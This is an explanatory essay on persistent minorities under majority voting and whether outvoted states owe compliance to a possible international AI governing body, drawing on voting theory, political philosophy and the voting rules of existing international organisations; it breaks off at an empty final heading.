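# Majority decisions and persistent minorities in international AI governing bodies

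## What is a persistent minority, and what would an AI governing body decide?

A persistent minority is a group of voters that loses nearly every vote, or every vote on the matters it cares about most, because the same majority keeps forming against it. The familiar examples are domestic, such as a linguistic minority whose party never enters government, but states can be in the same position inside an international organisation. Sixty poor countries can outvote ten rich ones year after year if each state has one vote, while the rich countries can outvote the poor ones if votes are weighted by financial contribution.

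The problem matters for artificial intelligence because scholars have proposed global institutions to govern it, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Here, an AI governing body means an international or supranational organisation that could make binding rules on AI for states or developers. It would mainly deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Its members would often disagree, so it would need a voting rule, which would largely determine who loses.

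As of October 2026, no global body has a mandate to make rules on frontier AI that bind states. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) calls international responses to AI "overwhelmingly non-binding". The United Nations General Assembly has voted on AI, but its resolutions are only recommendations. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members made some commitments themselves but only called on technology companies to respect human rights. The European Union has binding powers over AI models, but only within its own market. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member on matters of security, but the United States or China could veto any attempt to use that power on AI. Most of the evidence on outvoted states therefore comes from trade, finance, the oceans and nuclear energy.

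### Majority rule, legitimacy and authority

Under simple majority rule, a proposal passes if more than half of the votes cast are in favour. Many organisations require a supermajority for important matters, which is a larger share, such as two thirds. The number or share of votes that a proposal needs is its quota. If no proposal reaches the quota, the default applies, which is usually the existing rule.

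Legitimacy is the moral right of a body to make and enforce binding decisions. A decision has authority if it gives those it addresses a duty to comply, even if they voted against it. A body can have legitimacy even when its decision lacks authority. For example, it might be justified in sending inspectors to a data centre while the state that opposed the visit has no duty to help them.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, Tom Christiano and Stefan Sciaraffa explain that international law binds states to the treaties they have joined and to the decisions of the bodies those treaties create, so long as a body stays within its powers. A government that joined an AI treaty and then lost a vote would have an immediate legal duty to comply. Whether it would also have a moral duty is less clear. Christiano and Sciaraffa report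 that few if any theorists think the consent of states alone justifies the authority of international institutions.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to rule, and researchers can measure it with surveys. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein asked about 1,000 delegates from around 50 international organisations to rate their own organisation. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), perceived legitimacy was higher in regional organisations than in global ones, and higher where non-state groups had access and members deliberated. The overview is a rough research note, and its author warns that much of it came from conversations with language models. Such ratings may help predict whether members will accept a decision, but they cannot settle whether a state that lost the vote ought to accept it.

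### Three ways to lose

Suppose a body of nine states decides by simple majority, so five votes carry a proposal if everyone votes. It votes six to three to inspect a data centre, over the host state's objection. The next month it votes on a different subject, the members divide differently, and the same state wins. That state has lost one vote, which is normal in any body that decides by voting.

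A state can also lose often through bad luck. Suppose that each of the nine members votes on every proposal independently, as if by tossing a coin. A given member loses whenever no more than three of the other eight agree with it, which has a probability of 93/256, or about 36 per cent. Over ten votes it should expect between three and four defeats, and it has roughly a 3 per cent chance of seven or more. Even after that many defeats, it is as likely as any other member to win the eleventh vote.

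Now suppose that five of the nine share an interest and always vote together. The other four hold 44 per cent of the votes but cannot change any result, even if they also vote together. They win only when the five want the same thing. With the coin-tossing members, a given state would lose ten votes in a row in about one of every 25,000 stretches of ten votes. With a fixed majority, the four lose ten in a row whenever the two sides disagree on ten consecutive votes.

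Counting defeats will not always identify a persistent minority. A state might win eight votes out of ten, all on budgets and meeting dates, but lose the two on whether its companies may train a new model. Despite its winning record, it belongs to a persistent minority on the matters it cares about most. Another state might have unusual views and lose nearly every vote, but to a different coalition each time. That state may be able to bargain its way out of the minority because the members of each majority, unlike a fixed bloc with enough votes of its own, will need extra votes on later issues.

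### What the body would vote on

A body with binding powers could set a compute threshold. This is the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. For example, the body could require safety tests for any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A state whose companies train such models would bear the cost and the delay. If the majority instead chose a threshold ten times higher, a state that wanted outside scrutiny of systems that could harm its people would lose. The threshold is easy to change, but its effects may be hard to reverse, since a dangerous model that escaped testing under a lax threshold would still exist after the threshold was lowered.

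A rule is "easy to change" only for those who can reach the quota of votes. A persistent minority cannot, so a formally reversible rule may bind it for as long as an irreversible one would.

Decisions on single training runs would be more contentious, because everyone would know which company and country they affect. If the body licenses a run over the objections of states that think it dangerous, those states carry a risk they voted against. Once training ends, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can leak or be released openly, and nobody can recall the copies. If the body refuses the licence, the developer's home state loses revenue and perhaps a military advantage. A later vote can grant the licence, but the developer will still have lost months. An order to halt a run partway through is technically easier to undo, because developers save partly trained versions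 as they go and can resume from them. But idle chips still cost money, and a rival outside the body's reach may gain ground during the halt. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, offers a precedent for voting on permits of this sort, although a mine can't be copied as a model can.

Inspection can cause a different kind of loss. A state that has to admit inspectors may expose trade secrets, security arrangements or military work, and a later vote cannot undo that. If the majority refuses an inspection, the state that requested it goes without reassurance, and the evidence may be gone by the time it asks again. The IAEA's inspectors report to a 35-member Board of Governors, on which 13 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. The Board can refer a violation to the Security Council, but as Forethought notes, the agency cannot itself act against the violator.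 An AI body that could order halts as well as inspections would have far more power, and AI is harder to inspect than uranium. Inspectors might need to look further into a developer's systems to learn anything useful, so a state that voted against the inspection could lose more.

The body might also distribute the benefits of AI as money, computing time or access to models. Poorer members that lose such a vote could go without technology they cannot buy elsewhere, while richer members that lose it would pay for others. Decisions about cash are the easiest to correct, since the next budget can raise a share or make up arrears, but a transfer of model weights or engineering skill is permanent. States sometimes apply their strictest voting rules to decisions they can reverse. The Seabed Authority's Council, for example, requires unanimity to distribute benefits but not for its other substantive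 decisions. Forethought's wider survey similarly finds that the strictest rules tend to cover money, security and changes to the founding treaty.

### How international organisations vote

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton 2015) sorts voting rules into three families, based on whether members have equal votes and how far a single member can block a decision.

Under unanimity, every member has a veto, so no state can be outvoted by a majority. But states that want action can fail every time, however many they are, because one objection preserves the default. In 2011, for example, Turkey used NATO's consensus rule to hold up planning for operations in Libya because it objected to French plans to keep political control of the campaign outside NATO. Blake and Payton expect unanimity to produce good compliance, since a government has little reason to break a rule it could have vetoed,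 but also gridlock and shallow agreements.

Under majority voting, each state has one vote and no state can block a decision alone. Decisions come faster and can require more of members, but states that expect to lose votes may refuse to join. When bauxite producers founded an association, Australia was the only developed country among them. It insisted on unanimity, and the others agreed to keep it in the association.

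Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, based on money, population or another measure. It attracts states whose contributions are essential to the organisation, but leaves the others with little influence and, on Blake and Payton's account, little incentive to comply with decisions they oppose. It can also give a minority of members a majority of votes. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, made up about 15 per cent of the membership but held 64 per cent of the votes on the Board of Governors (Lockwood Payton, 2010, *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*). The same countries would be a small minority in a body with one vote per state, so which states form the persistent minority depends on the voting rule.

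To see how common each family is, Blake and Payton collected the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, about 80 per cent of those that met their criteria. For each, they recorded the rule its highest body used for ordinary substantive decisions. Majority voting was the most common at 45 per cent, followed by unanimity at 35 per cent and weighted voting at 20 per cent, as rounded by Forethought. Half of the organisations began with fewer than ten members, so these shares describe small regional bodies at least as much as the United Nations.

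An AI body would probably be larger, and Blake and Payton's statistical model estimates how size, membership and mandate affect the choice of voting rule. For an organisation with no major power among its founders and no security or economic mandate, the predicted chance of unanimity is about one half with five founders, about one quarter with fifteen, and close to zero beyond forty, where the chance of majority voting passes 90 per cent. A security mandate raises the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points in a body of average size. The presence of a major power raises the chance of weighted voting by 8 points, and being a bank or fund raises it by 76. A global AI body would have many members, which favours majority voting, a security mandate, which favours unanimity, and major powers, which favour weighted voting. It might also pool money for computing, which would favour weighted voting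 further. Blake and Payton call their findings preliminary.

Many real organisations also mix the families. Posner, in *Voting rules in international organizations*, lists the World Trade Organization (WTO), the IMF, the World Bank, the Seabed Authority and the Security Council as users of supermajority rules, some of which add weighted votes, separate chambers or vetoes. The right to leave also varies with the voting rule. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, on the political science blog The Loop, reports exit clauses in 41 per cent of organisations that decide by unanimity, 57 per cent of those with majority voting and one vote per state, and 77 per cent of those with weighted votes. States that give up the veto seem more inclined to keep a right to leave, although this correlation does not show that one caused the other.

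Formal rules can also give a misleading picture of how members decide. Lockwood Payton found that roughly three quarters of General Assembly resolutions pass without a vote, and that the WTO hardly ever holds one, though its charter allows decisions by simple majority. Members look for consensus instead, which in most organisations means that nobody objects strongly enough to stop the decision. They bargain with a fair idea of how a vote would go. A state that expects to lose may stay silent because a recorded defeat would gain it nothing, or because a larger state has offered it aid or support on another matter. The voting record doesn't show these unspoken objections, so a count of lost votes will tend to undercount persistent minorities.

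## Does majority rule keep its authority over people who always lose?

Majority rule has authority over a losing voter if she has a duty to accept the result, and not only a self-interested reason such as fear of reprisals or hope of a later favour. Philosophers have mostly asked whether citizens of a single democracy have this duty. Their usual answer is that someone who had an equal say should accept the result even if she thinks it wrong. That is easy to accept for anyone who wins about as often as other people do, but much harder to defend to someone who knows she will keep losing.

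The question is difficult partly because people tend to treat democracy, political equality and majority rule as one idea. Saunders (2010) separates them in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*. A group is democratic if its decisions respond to its members' expressed wishes, and politically equal if each member has an equal chance of influencing those decisions. A group could meet both conditions without majority rule, for example by drawing one ballot at random and adopting the option marked on it. Someone who believes in democracy and equality therefore still needs a reason to let the majority decide.

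### Equal votes and equal voters

The best-known formal argument comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. In 1952 he proved that simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

- **Decisiveness:** the rule gives a result for any set of votes, even if that result is a tie.
- **Anonymity:** if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if every voter switches sides, the result reverses, so neither option has a head start.
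- **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is tied or winning, and one voter moves towards it while nobody else changes, that option wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose that four of nine voters support a proposal, four oppose it and one abstains. If everyone switched sides, the count would still be four to four, so the result would have to stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, and only a tie stays the same when reversed. Equal numbers must therefore produce a tie. If the abstainer votes for the proposal, positive responsiveness requires it to pass, and to keep passing as more voters join its side. The side with more votes always wins, which is simple majority rule.

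May's theorem has limits whoever the voters are. It covers only two options, while most political choices start with more, and whoever narrows them to two may decide the outcome. It also excludes rules that involve chance. Supermajority rules fail neutrality because they favour the default, but as Saunders notes, May accepted that people might give up neutrality to entrench constitutional rights.

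A persistent minority has a different complaint. In the earlier example of nine voters, five always vote together, yet every vote meets all four of May's conditions. If one of the five swapped ballots with one of the other four, the count would not change. The conditions apply only to the ballots in a single vote, regardless of who lost earlier votes. The theorem does not establish the further premise that a rule which treats all ballots alike also treats all voters as equals, and here that premise fails. Saunders rejects it for this case because the five have in effect become one person with a heavier vote.

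Replacing majority rule to help persistent minorities still involves a tradeoff. Any other fixed rule for choosing between two options violates at least one of the conditions in May's theorem, usually by giving some voters more weight or by favoring the default.

### The average voter's chance of winning

Another argument for majority rule is that it gives each voter the best chance of being on the winning side. Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor showed this in separate articles in 1969. They assumed that each voter is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, and that voters decide independently.

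The nine coin-tossing members described earlier fit these assumptions, and each wins about 64 per cent of the time under simple majority rule. If a proposal needs six votes, the figure falls to 61 per cent, because a voter's better chance of blocking proposals she dislikes is outweighed by her worse chance of passing those she wants. If a proposal needs all nine votes, the figure is barely above 50 per cent, because she can block anything she dislikes but almost never gets anything she wants. The argument also assumes that an unwanted decision is no worse than the failure of a wanted one. Someone who fears unwanted decisions more could reasonably prefer a higher quota.

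This reasoning still holds when votes are correlated, as long as everyone is equally likely to be in the majority. If the nine drew lots before every vote to decide which five would form a bloc, majority rule would still offer everyone the best odds. The reasoning no longer holds for everyone when the same five people form the bloc each time. Suppose that the two sides disagree on every proposal, and that each side wants change half the time. Under simple majority rule the five always win and the four never do, so the average voter wins 56 per cent of the time. If a proposal needed six votes, nothing would pass, and each side would win whenever it preferred the default. The average would drop to 50 per cent, but members of the minority would win half the time instead of never.

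When the same people always lose, majority rule still gives voters the highest average chance of winning, but the assumption that each voter has that chance is false. Members of the minority have little reason to choose a rule for its high average when only other people's wins contribute to it.

Saunders makes a similar point about self-determination. In the example, eight people face eight decisions, and five of them always disagree with the other three. If people govern themselves only when they get their way, majority rule produces 40 units of self-determination, eight for each of the five and none for the three. If each side decided in proportion to its numbers, the total would fall to 34, but everyone would have a share, with five units for each member of the larger side and three for each member of the smaller. A critic might answer that people govern themselves simply by taking part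 in the vote. Saunders replies that this would be true under any democratic procedure, so the argument from self-determination would no longer favour majority rule.

Fixed blocs more directly weaken the claim that majorities are usually right. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, holds that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If nine voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of them is right about 73 per cent of the time. But if five of them always vote alike, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, which makes it no more reliable than any one of the voters it outvotes. And if two groups disagree only because they want different things, there may be no correct answer for a majority to find.

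### Economizers and aesthetes

The political theorist Peter Jones gave a simple example of the problem in 1983, which Saunders adapts. Three quarters of a society are economizers, who care only about material possessions. The other quarter are aesthetes, who would pay more for beauty and a clean environment. The society must make four decisions, on matters such as pollution controls, street cleaning and tree planting, each between a cheap option and an attractive one.

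Under majority rule the economizers win all four decisions, which seems unfair. If the two groups tossed a coin each time or took turns, the aesthetes could expect to win two of the four. That seems unfair too, since the aesthetes are only a quarter of the population. Saunders concludes that a fair outcome would be proportional, with the economizers winning three decisions and the aesthetes one.

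Even if every economizer agreed that the aesthetes should win occasionally, the aesthetes might still lose every time if each economizer decided separately when to vote with them. For the aesthetes to win, about a third of the economizers would have to change sides on the same decision, and Saunders points out that majority rule gives them no way to coordinate this.

The example is persuasive partly because its decisions are separate and of similar importance. A city can spend heavily on planting trees and still spend little on cleaning its streets. Some choices come only once, or matter so much more than the rest that winning a few small votes would not make up for losing. For these, Saunders falls back on giving each side a chance of winning in proportion to its numbers. The example does show, more narrowly, that equal votes can produce a pattern of results that seems unfair even though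 nobody has cheated and no single result is outrageous.

### Public equality and its limits

Christiano's (2011) defence of democratic decisions in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* does not depend on anyone's odds of winning. He starts from the principle that a just society advances its members' interests equally. But members disagree about what this requires, and each has an interest in having their own judgement respected. The society must therefore treat them as equals in a way that each of them can see, which Christiano calls public equality. It is not enough to treat them as equals by a standard that only a few accept.

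On his account, a society achieves public equality by giving everyone an equal say in making its laws, along with basic liberal rights and an economic minimum. Citizens can still disagree about tax or schools, since they can all see that they have the same standing in settling the matter. The duty to comply also comes from this equality, because someone who ignores a democratic law because he disagrees with it puts his own judgement above everyone else's.

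Because authority has this source, it also has limits. Christiano thinks a decision that clearly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights has no authority at all. He imagines a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision had some authority, the harm to one person might be too small to outweigh it, and she would have to accept her exclusion, which Christiano thinks is plainly wrong.

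Members of a persistent minority keep their votes and may keep all their liberties, so this limit does not obviously apply to them. But two of Christiano's premises are harder to defend in their case. He argues that equal votes are especially suitable where people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. A linguistic minority has far more at stake in a vote on the language of schools than the majority, whose own language is safe either way. His other premise is that people can see that their society treats them as equals, and a long run of inevitable defeats gives the losers reason to doubt that it does.

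Christiano argues that a democracy's authority is limited when society leaves persistent minorities below a minimum level of success. Su (2019) explains in *How to Justify Democracy to the “Constant Losers”* that Christiano sees their condition as a kind of alienation. They cannot correct the biases against them or make sense of the norms that govern their community, and they have no dealings with fellow citizens that would confirm their equal standing. Christiano therefore wants electoral rules to secure that minimum for them.

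Greenaway (2015), in *Democracy and the Interests of the Entrenched Minority*, reaches a similar view by a different argument. He accepts a duty to comply with democratic law, but only until the law's consequences become bad enough to cross a threshold. He defines an entrenched minority as a group whose interests consistently conflict with the majority's and which cannot reasonably expect to change the majority's mind through politics. In his view, the existence of such a group crosses the threshold because it shows that the procedure no longer gives equal consideration to everyone's interests. The state must then do something to offset the group's position before it can again claim a right to the group's compliance.

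Both views are most plausible when exclusion is total and permanent, and offer much less guidance about a group that wins one vote in ten. Su objects that Christiano's approach lacks an objective way to determine how bad the results must be, and Greenaway largely leaves aside the general question of where such thresholds lie. It is also unclear which laws would lose their authority over the minority. A minority that always loses votes on language might have no duty to obey the language laws, but it would be odd if its members also had no duty to obey the speed limit.

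### Are the losers less powerful, or only unlucky?

Abizadeh (2021) argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that members of a persistent minority have less power than other citizens, even when everyone has an equal vote. He rejects the view that they have equal power and are just unlucky that so few people agree with them. In his view, numbers are a source of power. A voter whose preferences most people tend to share, across many issues and over a long time, has more power over decisions than a voter whose preferences few people share, even without controlling anyone. Unequal procedures, such as a federal system that departs from strict majority rule, may therefore sometimes be necessary to make citizens equal.

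If Abizadeh is right, his argument removes a standard objection to special protection for minorities, that it sacrifices equality for something else. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, think he is wrong about where the inequality lies. They imagine a place where 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters regularly vote in a plebiscite on white supremacy. All the white voters vote yes and all the black voters vote no. No single voter can change the result. If one white voter switched sides, the measure would still pass by 2,000,000 votes to 1,000,001. Standard measures of voting power, which ignore how people are likely to vote, also give every voter equal power.

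Abizadeh's own measure gives partial credit to anyone who votes with the winning side, even if the result would have been the same without that vote. But a black voter who voted yes would earn almost exactly the same credit as a white voter who did. To find a difference, one has to assume that whatever might have led a white voter to oppose the proposal would have led the other white voters to oppose it too. Ingham and Kolodny reject this reasoning. They compare it to crediting a man with power over the weather because rain usually follows his prayers, even though he prays only on mornings when the newspaper forecasts rain and it would have rained anyway.

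They add a case in which a member of the minority comes out ahead. Voter 1 disagrees with voters 4 and 5 on every question. Voters 2 and 3 usually side with voters 4 and 5, but one time in five they side with voter 1. On Abizadeh's measure, a voter on the winning side scores 1 if that side has three votes, 3/4 if it has four and 3/5 if it has all five. Suppose voter 1 favours a proposal. Her expected score is 0.20 if she votes for it, since she wins only when voters 2 and 3 join her, and 0.68 if she votes against it. Voter 5's expected scores are 0.15 for a vote in favour and 0.60 for a vote against. Voter 1 loses four votes out of five and voter 5 wins four out of five, yet voter 1 has more power because her vote is more likely to decide the result when the majority splits.

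This is a serious objection to the claim about individuals, but it does not show that the minority has no complaint, and Ingham and Kolodny do not suggest that it does. In their plebiscite, the white voters as a group decide every result, because the measure would fail if they all opposed it. The black voters could not change the outcome even by acting together. The policy is also oppressive, regardless of who has the power. The remedy depends on which of these is the real complaint. A federal system or extra votes might help if the problem is the group's lack of power, but a limit on what the majority may enact would be more suitable if the problem is how the majority uses its power.

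Libertarians and Bolsheviks lose constantly in most democracies, but Abizadeh does not want to compensate them. He therefore reserves the term "persistent minority" for groups whose members vote alike because of their place in a social structure, such as language, race, class or geography. Ingham and Kolodny doubt that he can justify this distinction, because if numbers are a source of power, a Bolshevik lacks power for the same reason as a member of a racial minority.

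### Can losers bargain their way into a new majority?

Some defenders of majority rule think persistent minorities are less common, and less helpless, than these examples suggest. The political scientists Nicholas Miller and Anthony McGann base their case on the fact that majorities can be unstable, which theorists had usually counted as a defect of majority rule.

Suppose nine voters belong to three groups of three and have to divide a fund of 90. Groups A and B agree to take 45 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer A 55 and keep 35, which makes both better off. B now has nothing and can make C a better offer. For any division, there is another that some majority would prefer. For Miller, this means that nobody has to lose permanently, so today's losers have a reason to keep following the rules. McGann adds that a governing coalition has a motive to look after the groups outside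 it, since a desperate group will accept little in return for its support from anyone willing to break up the coalition.

McGann also argues that supermajority rules can harm small minorities. Suppose eight voters form two groups of three and one group of two. If a proposal needs five votes, any two groups can pass it, so the smallest group is as useful a partner as the others. If it needs six, the two larger groups can pass it together and each can block it alone, but the group of two's votes are never needed. The higher quota protects minorities that are large enough to block and leaves smaller ones worse off. McGann therefore concludes that people who did not know which group they would belong to, and who wanted to avoid the worst position, should choose simple majority rule.

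The argument depends on three conditions. First, no group can have a majority by itself, which rules out both the bloc of five and the white voters in the plebiscite. Second, there must be something to trade, either a divisible good or a range of issues that matter more to some groups than to others. A parliament that handles hundreds of bills allows such trades, unlike a plebiscite on a single question. Third, members of the majority must be willing to desert their allies for a better offer, which people divided by religion or race may refuse to do. McGann can point to countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden, where parliaments face few outside checks and many different coalitions have governed. But he accepts that trading probably cannot satisfy both sides when they regard the same issue as vital to their survival.

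### Is it enough to lose fairly and keep one's rights?

Another reply, which Su calls pure proceduralism, is that losing a fair vote is not an injustice, however often it happens. On this view, every citizen has one vote of equal weight, and before anyone knows how the others will vote, each has the same chance of casting the decisive one. It is unfortunate for some people that their views are unpopular, but the rules did not cause that. Saunders answers that a minority that knows it will lose is like someone invited to settle a disagreement by tossing a biased coin. A proceduralist could reply that nobody rigged the vote, and that the minority loses because more people want something else.

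This reply is most convincing when the losers had a real chance to persuade. Su retells the story of the economizers with environmentalists as the minority. If they can speak freely, if the others take their arguments seriously, and if those arguments can affect how people vote, then the environmentalists have had a share in the decision even though they lost. But they usually can't tell whether these conditions were met. Voters don't have to give reasons, so a majority that listened and disagreed looks the same from outside as one that never listened. Su therefore wants the state to provide a channel for making the majority's reasons public. This would help where the two sides disagree about facts or justice, but less where their interests conflict, since the majority may understand the minority's case and still prefer to keep the benefit.

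Many persistent minorities want nothing unjust, and losing is no evidence against them. One argument is that some groups always lose because their ideas are bad, and that nobody owes the Ku Klux Klan an occasional victory. Saunders agrees that the Klan should never get its way, but he thinks this is because its policies are unjust, and they would be just as unacceptable if it won a majority.

This suggests a simpler remedy: protect basic rights from majority decisions and let the majority decide the rest. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, distinguishes institutions that protect individual rights, such as the US Bill of Rights, from those that protect a minority's interests, such as the US Senate's supermajority rule for legislation. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026), a follow-up, accepts that democracy needs some limits on majorities to protect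 rights and the democratic process. It objects to arrangements that regularly allow a partisan minority to thwart or rule over an electoral majority.

Basic rights may be enough protection when losing the remaining votes does people little harm. Economizers and aesthetes can probably live together on these terms if they disagree only about the number of trees on the high street. Saunders still thinks that rights are not enough, because fairness requires each group to get its way some of the time. His case becomes stronger as the stakes rise. A linguistic minority can have complete freedom of speech and still lose every vote on which language the schools and courts will use. Its members' children may then grow up unable to use the language outside the home, even if no court finds that anyone has violated the members' rights.

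## Do the same arguments hold when the voters are states?

Christiano argues that citizens should accept a lost vote because each has an equal claim to have their judgement respected. It is less obvious that states' judgements deserve equal respect.

May's theorem doesn't help here, because it counts India's vote and Tuvalu's equally, regardless of population. An international body could follow majority rule exactly and still give some people far more influence than others.

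### Equal states or equal people

The UN has 193 members, so 97 make a majority. On the UN's population estimates for 2024, the 97 least populous members, from Tuvalu (about 10,000 people) to Israel (about 9.4 million), together have roughly 280 million people, or 3.4 per cent of humanity. Even a two-thirds majority of 129 members could represent under 9 per cent. India and China together have about 35 per cent of humanity but only two of the 193 votes.

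Weighting votes by population would expose different states to the same problem. Seven countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) have just over half of the world's people and could outvote the other 186. Neither bloc is a realistic alliance, but the figures illustrate how far equality of states can diverge from equality of persons. As long as states differ in population, votes cannot be equal both per state and per person.

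Anyone who defends one vote per state has to explain why states should count equally whatever their populations. One answer is that each people governs itself, and that weighting votes by population would let a few very populous states run everyone else's affairs. That answer is weaker if states are only a convenient way to represent people. Equal votes then need a more practical justification, such as the need to persuade small countries to join.

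States also differ in how much a decision affects them. World trade accounts for only 10 to 15 per cent of some economies and nearly 60 to 70 per cent of others, according to a case study from Oxford University Press. Christiano (2016) argues in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* that power should be in proportion to stakes, which makes the usual equal vote look inappropriate between states.

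Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, doubts that stakes always differ as much as some theorists say, for example that Bangladeshis have more at stake in climate policy than Britons do. Bangladeshis may want a lower limit on warming, Lefkowitz replies, but in the long run both peoples have an equal interest in where the limit is set. In AI governance, how equal the stakes are depends on the decision. If a system could kill people in any country, everyone has a large stake in whether a developer may build it. Stakes are much less equal in a vote on how to share computing time, or on a licence fee that only three countries' companies would pay.

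### Losing at home and again abroad

Voting by states adds a stage at which people can lose. Suppose a third of a country's voters want safety tests for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They lose at home, and their government asks the international body for a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. It loses there too, and the body adopts 10<sup>27</sup>. Nobody at the international meeting argued for the threshold these voters wanted, and they don't even get their own government's weaker proposal.

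A group can be a minority in every member state at once. Suppose nine states have 100 voters each, and 40 voters in each state want the strict rule. In a world assembly elected by proportional representation, these 360 people would have 40 per cent of the seats. In a body of government delegates, they would have none of the nine votes. They would lose a straight majority vote in either body, but in the assembly they could argue their case and look for allies. Lefkowitz makes this point against Christiano's preference for negotiation between states, in which governments might voice only the views of their domestic majorities.

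Counting by state can also turn a minority of people into a majority of votes. If each of the nine states has 100 voters, a proposal can pass by five votes to four with the support of 51 voters in each of five states and nobody in the other four, which is 28 per cent of all voters.

These examples depend on the assumption that governments speak for a majority at home, but many do not. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that a government that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on when it consents to a treaty. So we may learn little about a state's people from its record of defeats. For example, most people living under an autocracy may welcome its defeat in a vote on the use of AI for surveillance.

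A state may be subject to a body's rules even if it stays out. Treaties formally bind only the states that join them, but customary law also covers states that never signed anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this law grows out of what states generally do and accept as binding, and it exempts only states that have persistently dissented. Economic pressure probably matters more. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a country must belong to the WTO to take part effectively in the world economy, and that membership means accepting many intrusive rules. They call a weak democracy's participation "hardly voluntary".

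An AI body could have the same effect if its members controlled the supply of advanced chips and sold them only to buyers who followed its rules. To buy them, a country outside the body would have to follow rules it had no vote on. In that respect, it would be worse off than a member that was always outvoted.

### An association that states may refuse to join

One response is to rely on agreement instead of international voting as a source of authority. Christiano hopes that the world will eventually have much more centralised democratic institutions, but he thinks it would be self-defeating to attempt a global federal state now, or even in the next couple of hundred years. He thinks this is mainly because nobody can yet handle the information needed to integrate so many societies into one effective, accountable and just system, and less because of selfishness or xenophobia. A global parliament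 would also lack the parties and interest groups that make national elections work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as not having even begun to form internationally.

Christiano's alternative is a fair voluntary association of states, in which governments take on obligations by agreeing to them on fair terms. He gives three reasons for building on states. They are by far the most effective means of making power accountable to people. They have developed systems of rights and public services over centuries, which a world majority could damage by overriding them. And democratic governments can represent their citizens abroad. He adds that consent leaves room for experiment, which is useful when nobody knows the best way to reach a goal such as ending poverty.

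The right to refuse has limits because Christiano regards some aims as morally mandatory, including peace and security, protection from the worst human rights violations, avoiding environmental disaster, relieving severe poverty, and decent arrangements for trade. A state may turn down a particular agreement in good faith if reasonable people could disagree about its merits, but it must offer a feasible alternative. It may not refuse in order to benefit from other countries' efforts without contributing, or because it rejects what 97 per cent of well-informed scientists believe, as in the denial of human-caused climate change. It also may not hold out for a rival scheme if the resulting lack of coordination would defeat the purpose, as it would if a group of drivers adopted their own rules of the road. A state that refuses on such grounds loses its immunity, and others may then pressure it,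 or perhaps even coerce it, if that is proportionate and prudent.

Christiano argues that agreements must also be fair, which requires more than the absence of force and fraud. States should have roughly equal bargaining power, or power in proportion to their populations and stakes. In practice, poor states usually lose more when no agreement is reached, and rich states can send larger teams of experts. He suggests open multilateral conferences, because wealthy governments do not like to be seen exploiting poor ones, and coalitions of developing countries, which he compares to trade unions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote accepts that the present system may not be very legitimate by this standard.

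According to Lefkowitz, Christiano thinks such an association would serve a persistent minority better than a global democracy would, because states can decline to negotiate or sign. That protection is valuable to a government that can see the majority forming before it joins, but much less useful afterwards. A state that has agreed to decide by vote has consented to the procedure, perhaps before anyone knew which countries would have frontier developers, and its treaty obligations continue after a stable majority has formed against it. It could still complain that the original bargain was unfair, but repeated defeat would not by itself release it from those obligations.

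### Is refusal a right, or only sometimes harmless?

Lefkowitz agrees that there should be no global parliament for now but thinks Christiano has missed the main reason. On this view, the first question is whether states need common rules to treat each other justly. If they can avoid damaging one another's fundamental interests by limiting their dealings, joining a body that makes such rules is optional. A state that is forced to join anyway and becomes a persistent minority is wronged twice, first by being in that position and again by being "needlessly compelled" into it.

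If states cannot avoid damaging each other, they have a duty to submit to common rules. Lefkowitz thinks this duty currently covers a fairly short list of rules, mainly bans on aggressive war and on intervention in other states, along with rules that hold states responsible for harms such as cross-border pollution. A common market in some class of goods might benefit everybody, but no state has a duty to the others to join it.

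Christiano answers that the world already has a thin, decentralised political system. Nearly all states recognise that they must cooperate on the mandatory aims but disagree about how, so they need a way to reach decisions. His list of mandatory aims includes poverty and trade, which Lefkowitz's does not. The difference would matter to a poor country that kept losing votes on access to AI. On Christiano's view, it could argue that richer members have a duty to agree to some arrangement, while on Lefkowitz's it might have to treat the matter as ordinary bargaining.

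Christiano has a less complete answer to the worry about people whom governments fail to represent. Álvarez argues in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation* that Christiano's model does not take enough account of what international legitimacy requires of national democracies. Christiano concedes that rich democracies have treated foreigners badly on farm subsidies, aid and carbon emissions because of a bias towards their own citizens, but he denies that this bias is inherent. He argues that citizens can care about strangers abroad, as some opponents of the Vietnam War did, and that having to negotiate on fairer terms might encourage them to. This answer rests on a hope about future voters, and it gives minorities within a country no additional voice.

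### Judging a body by what it does

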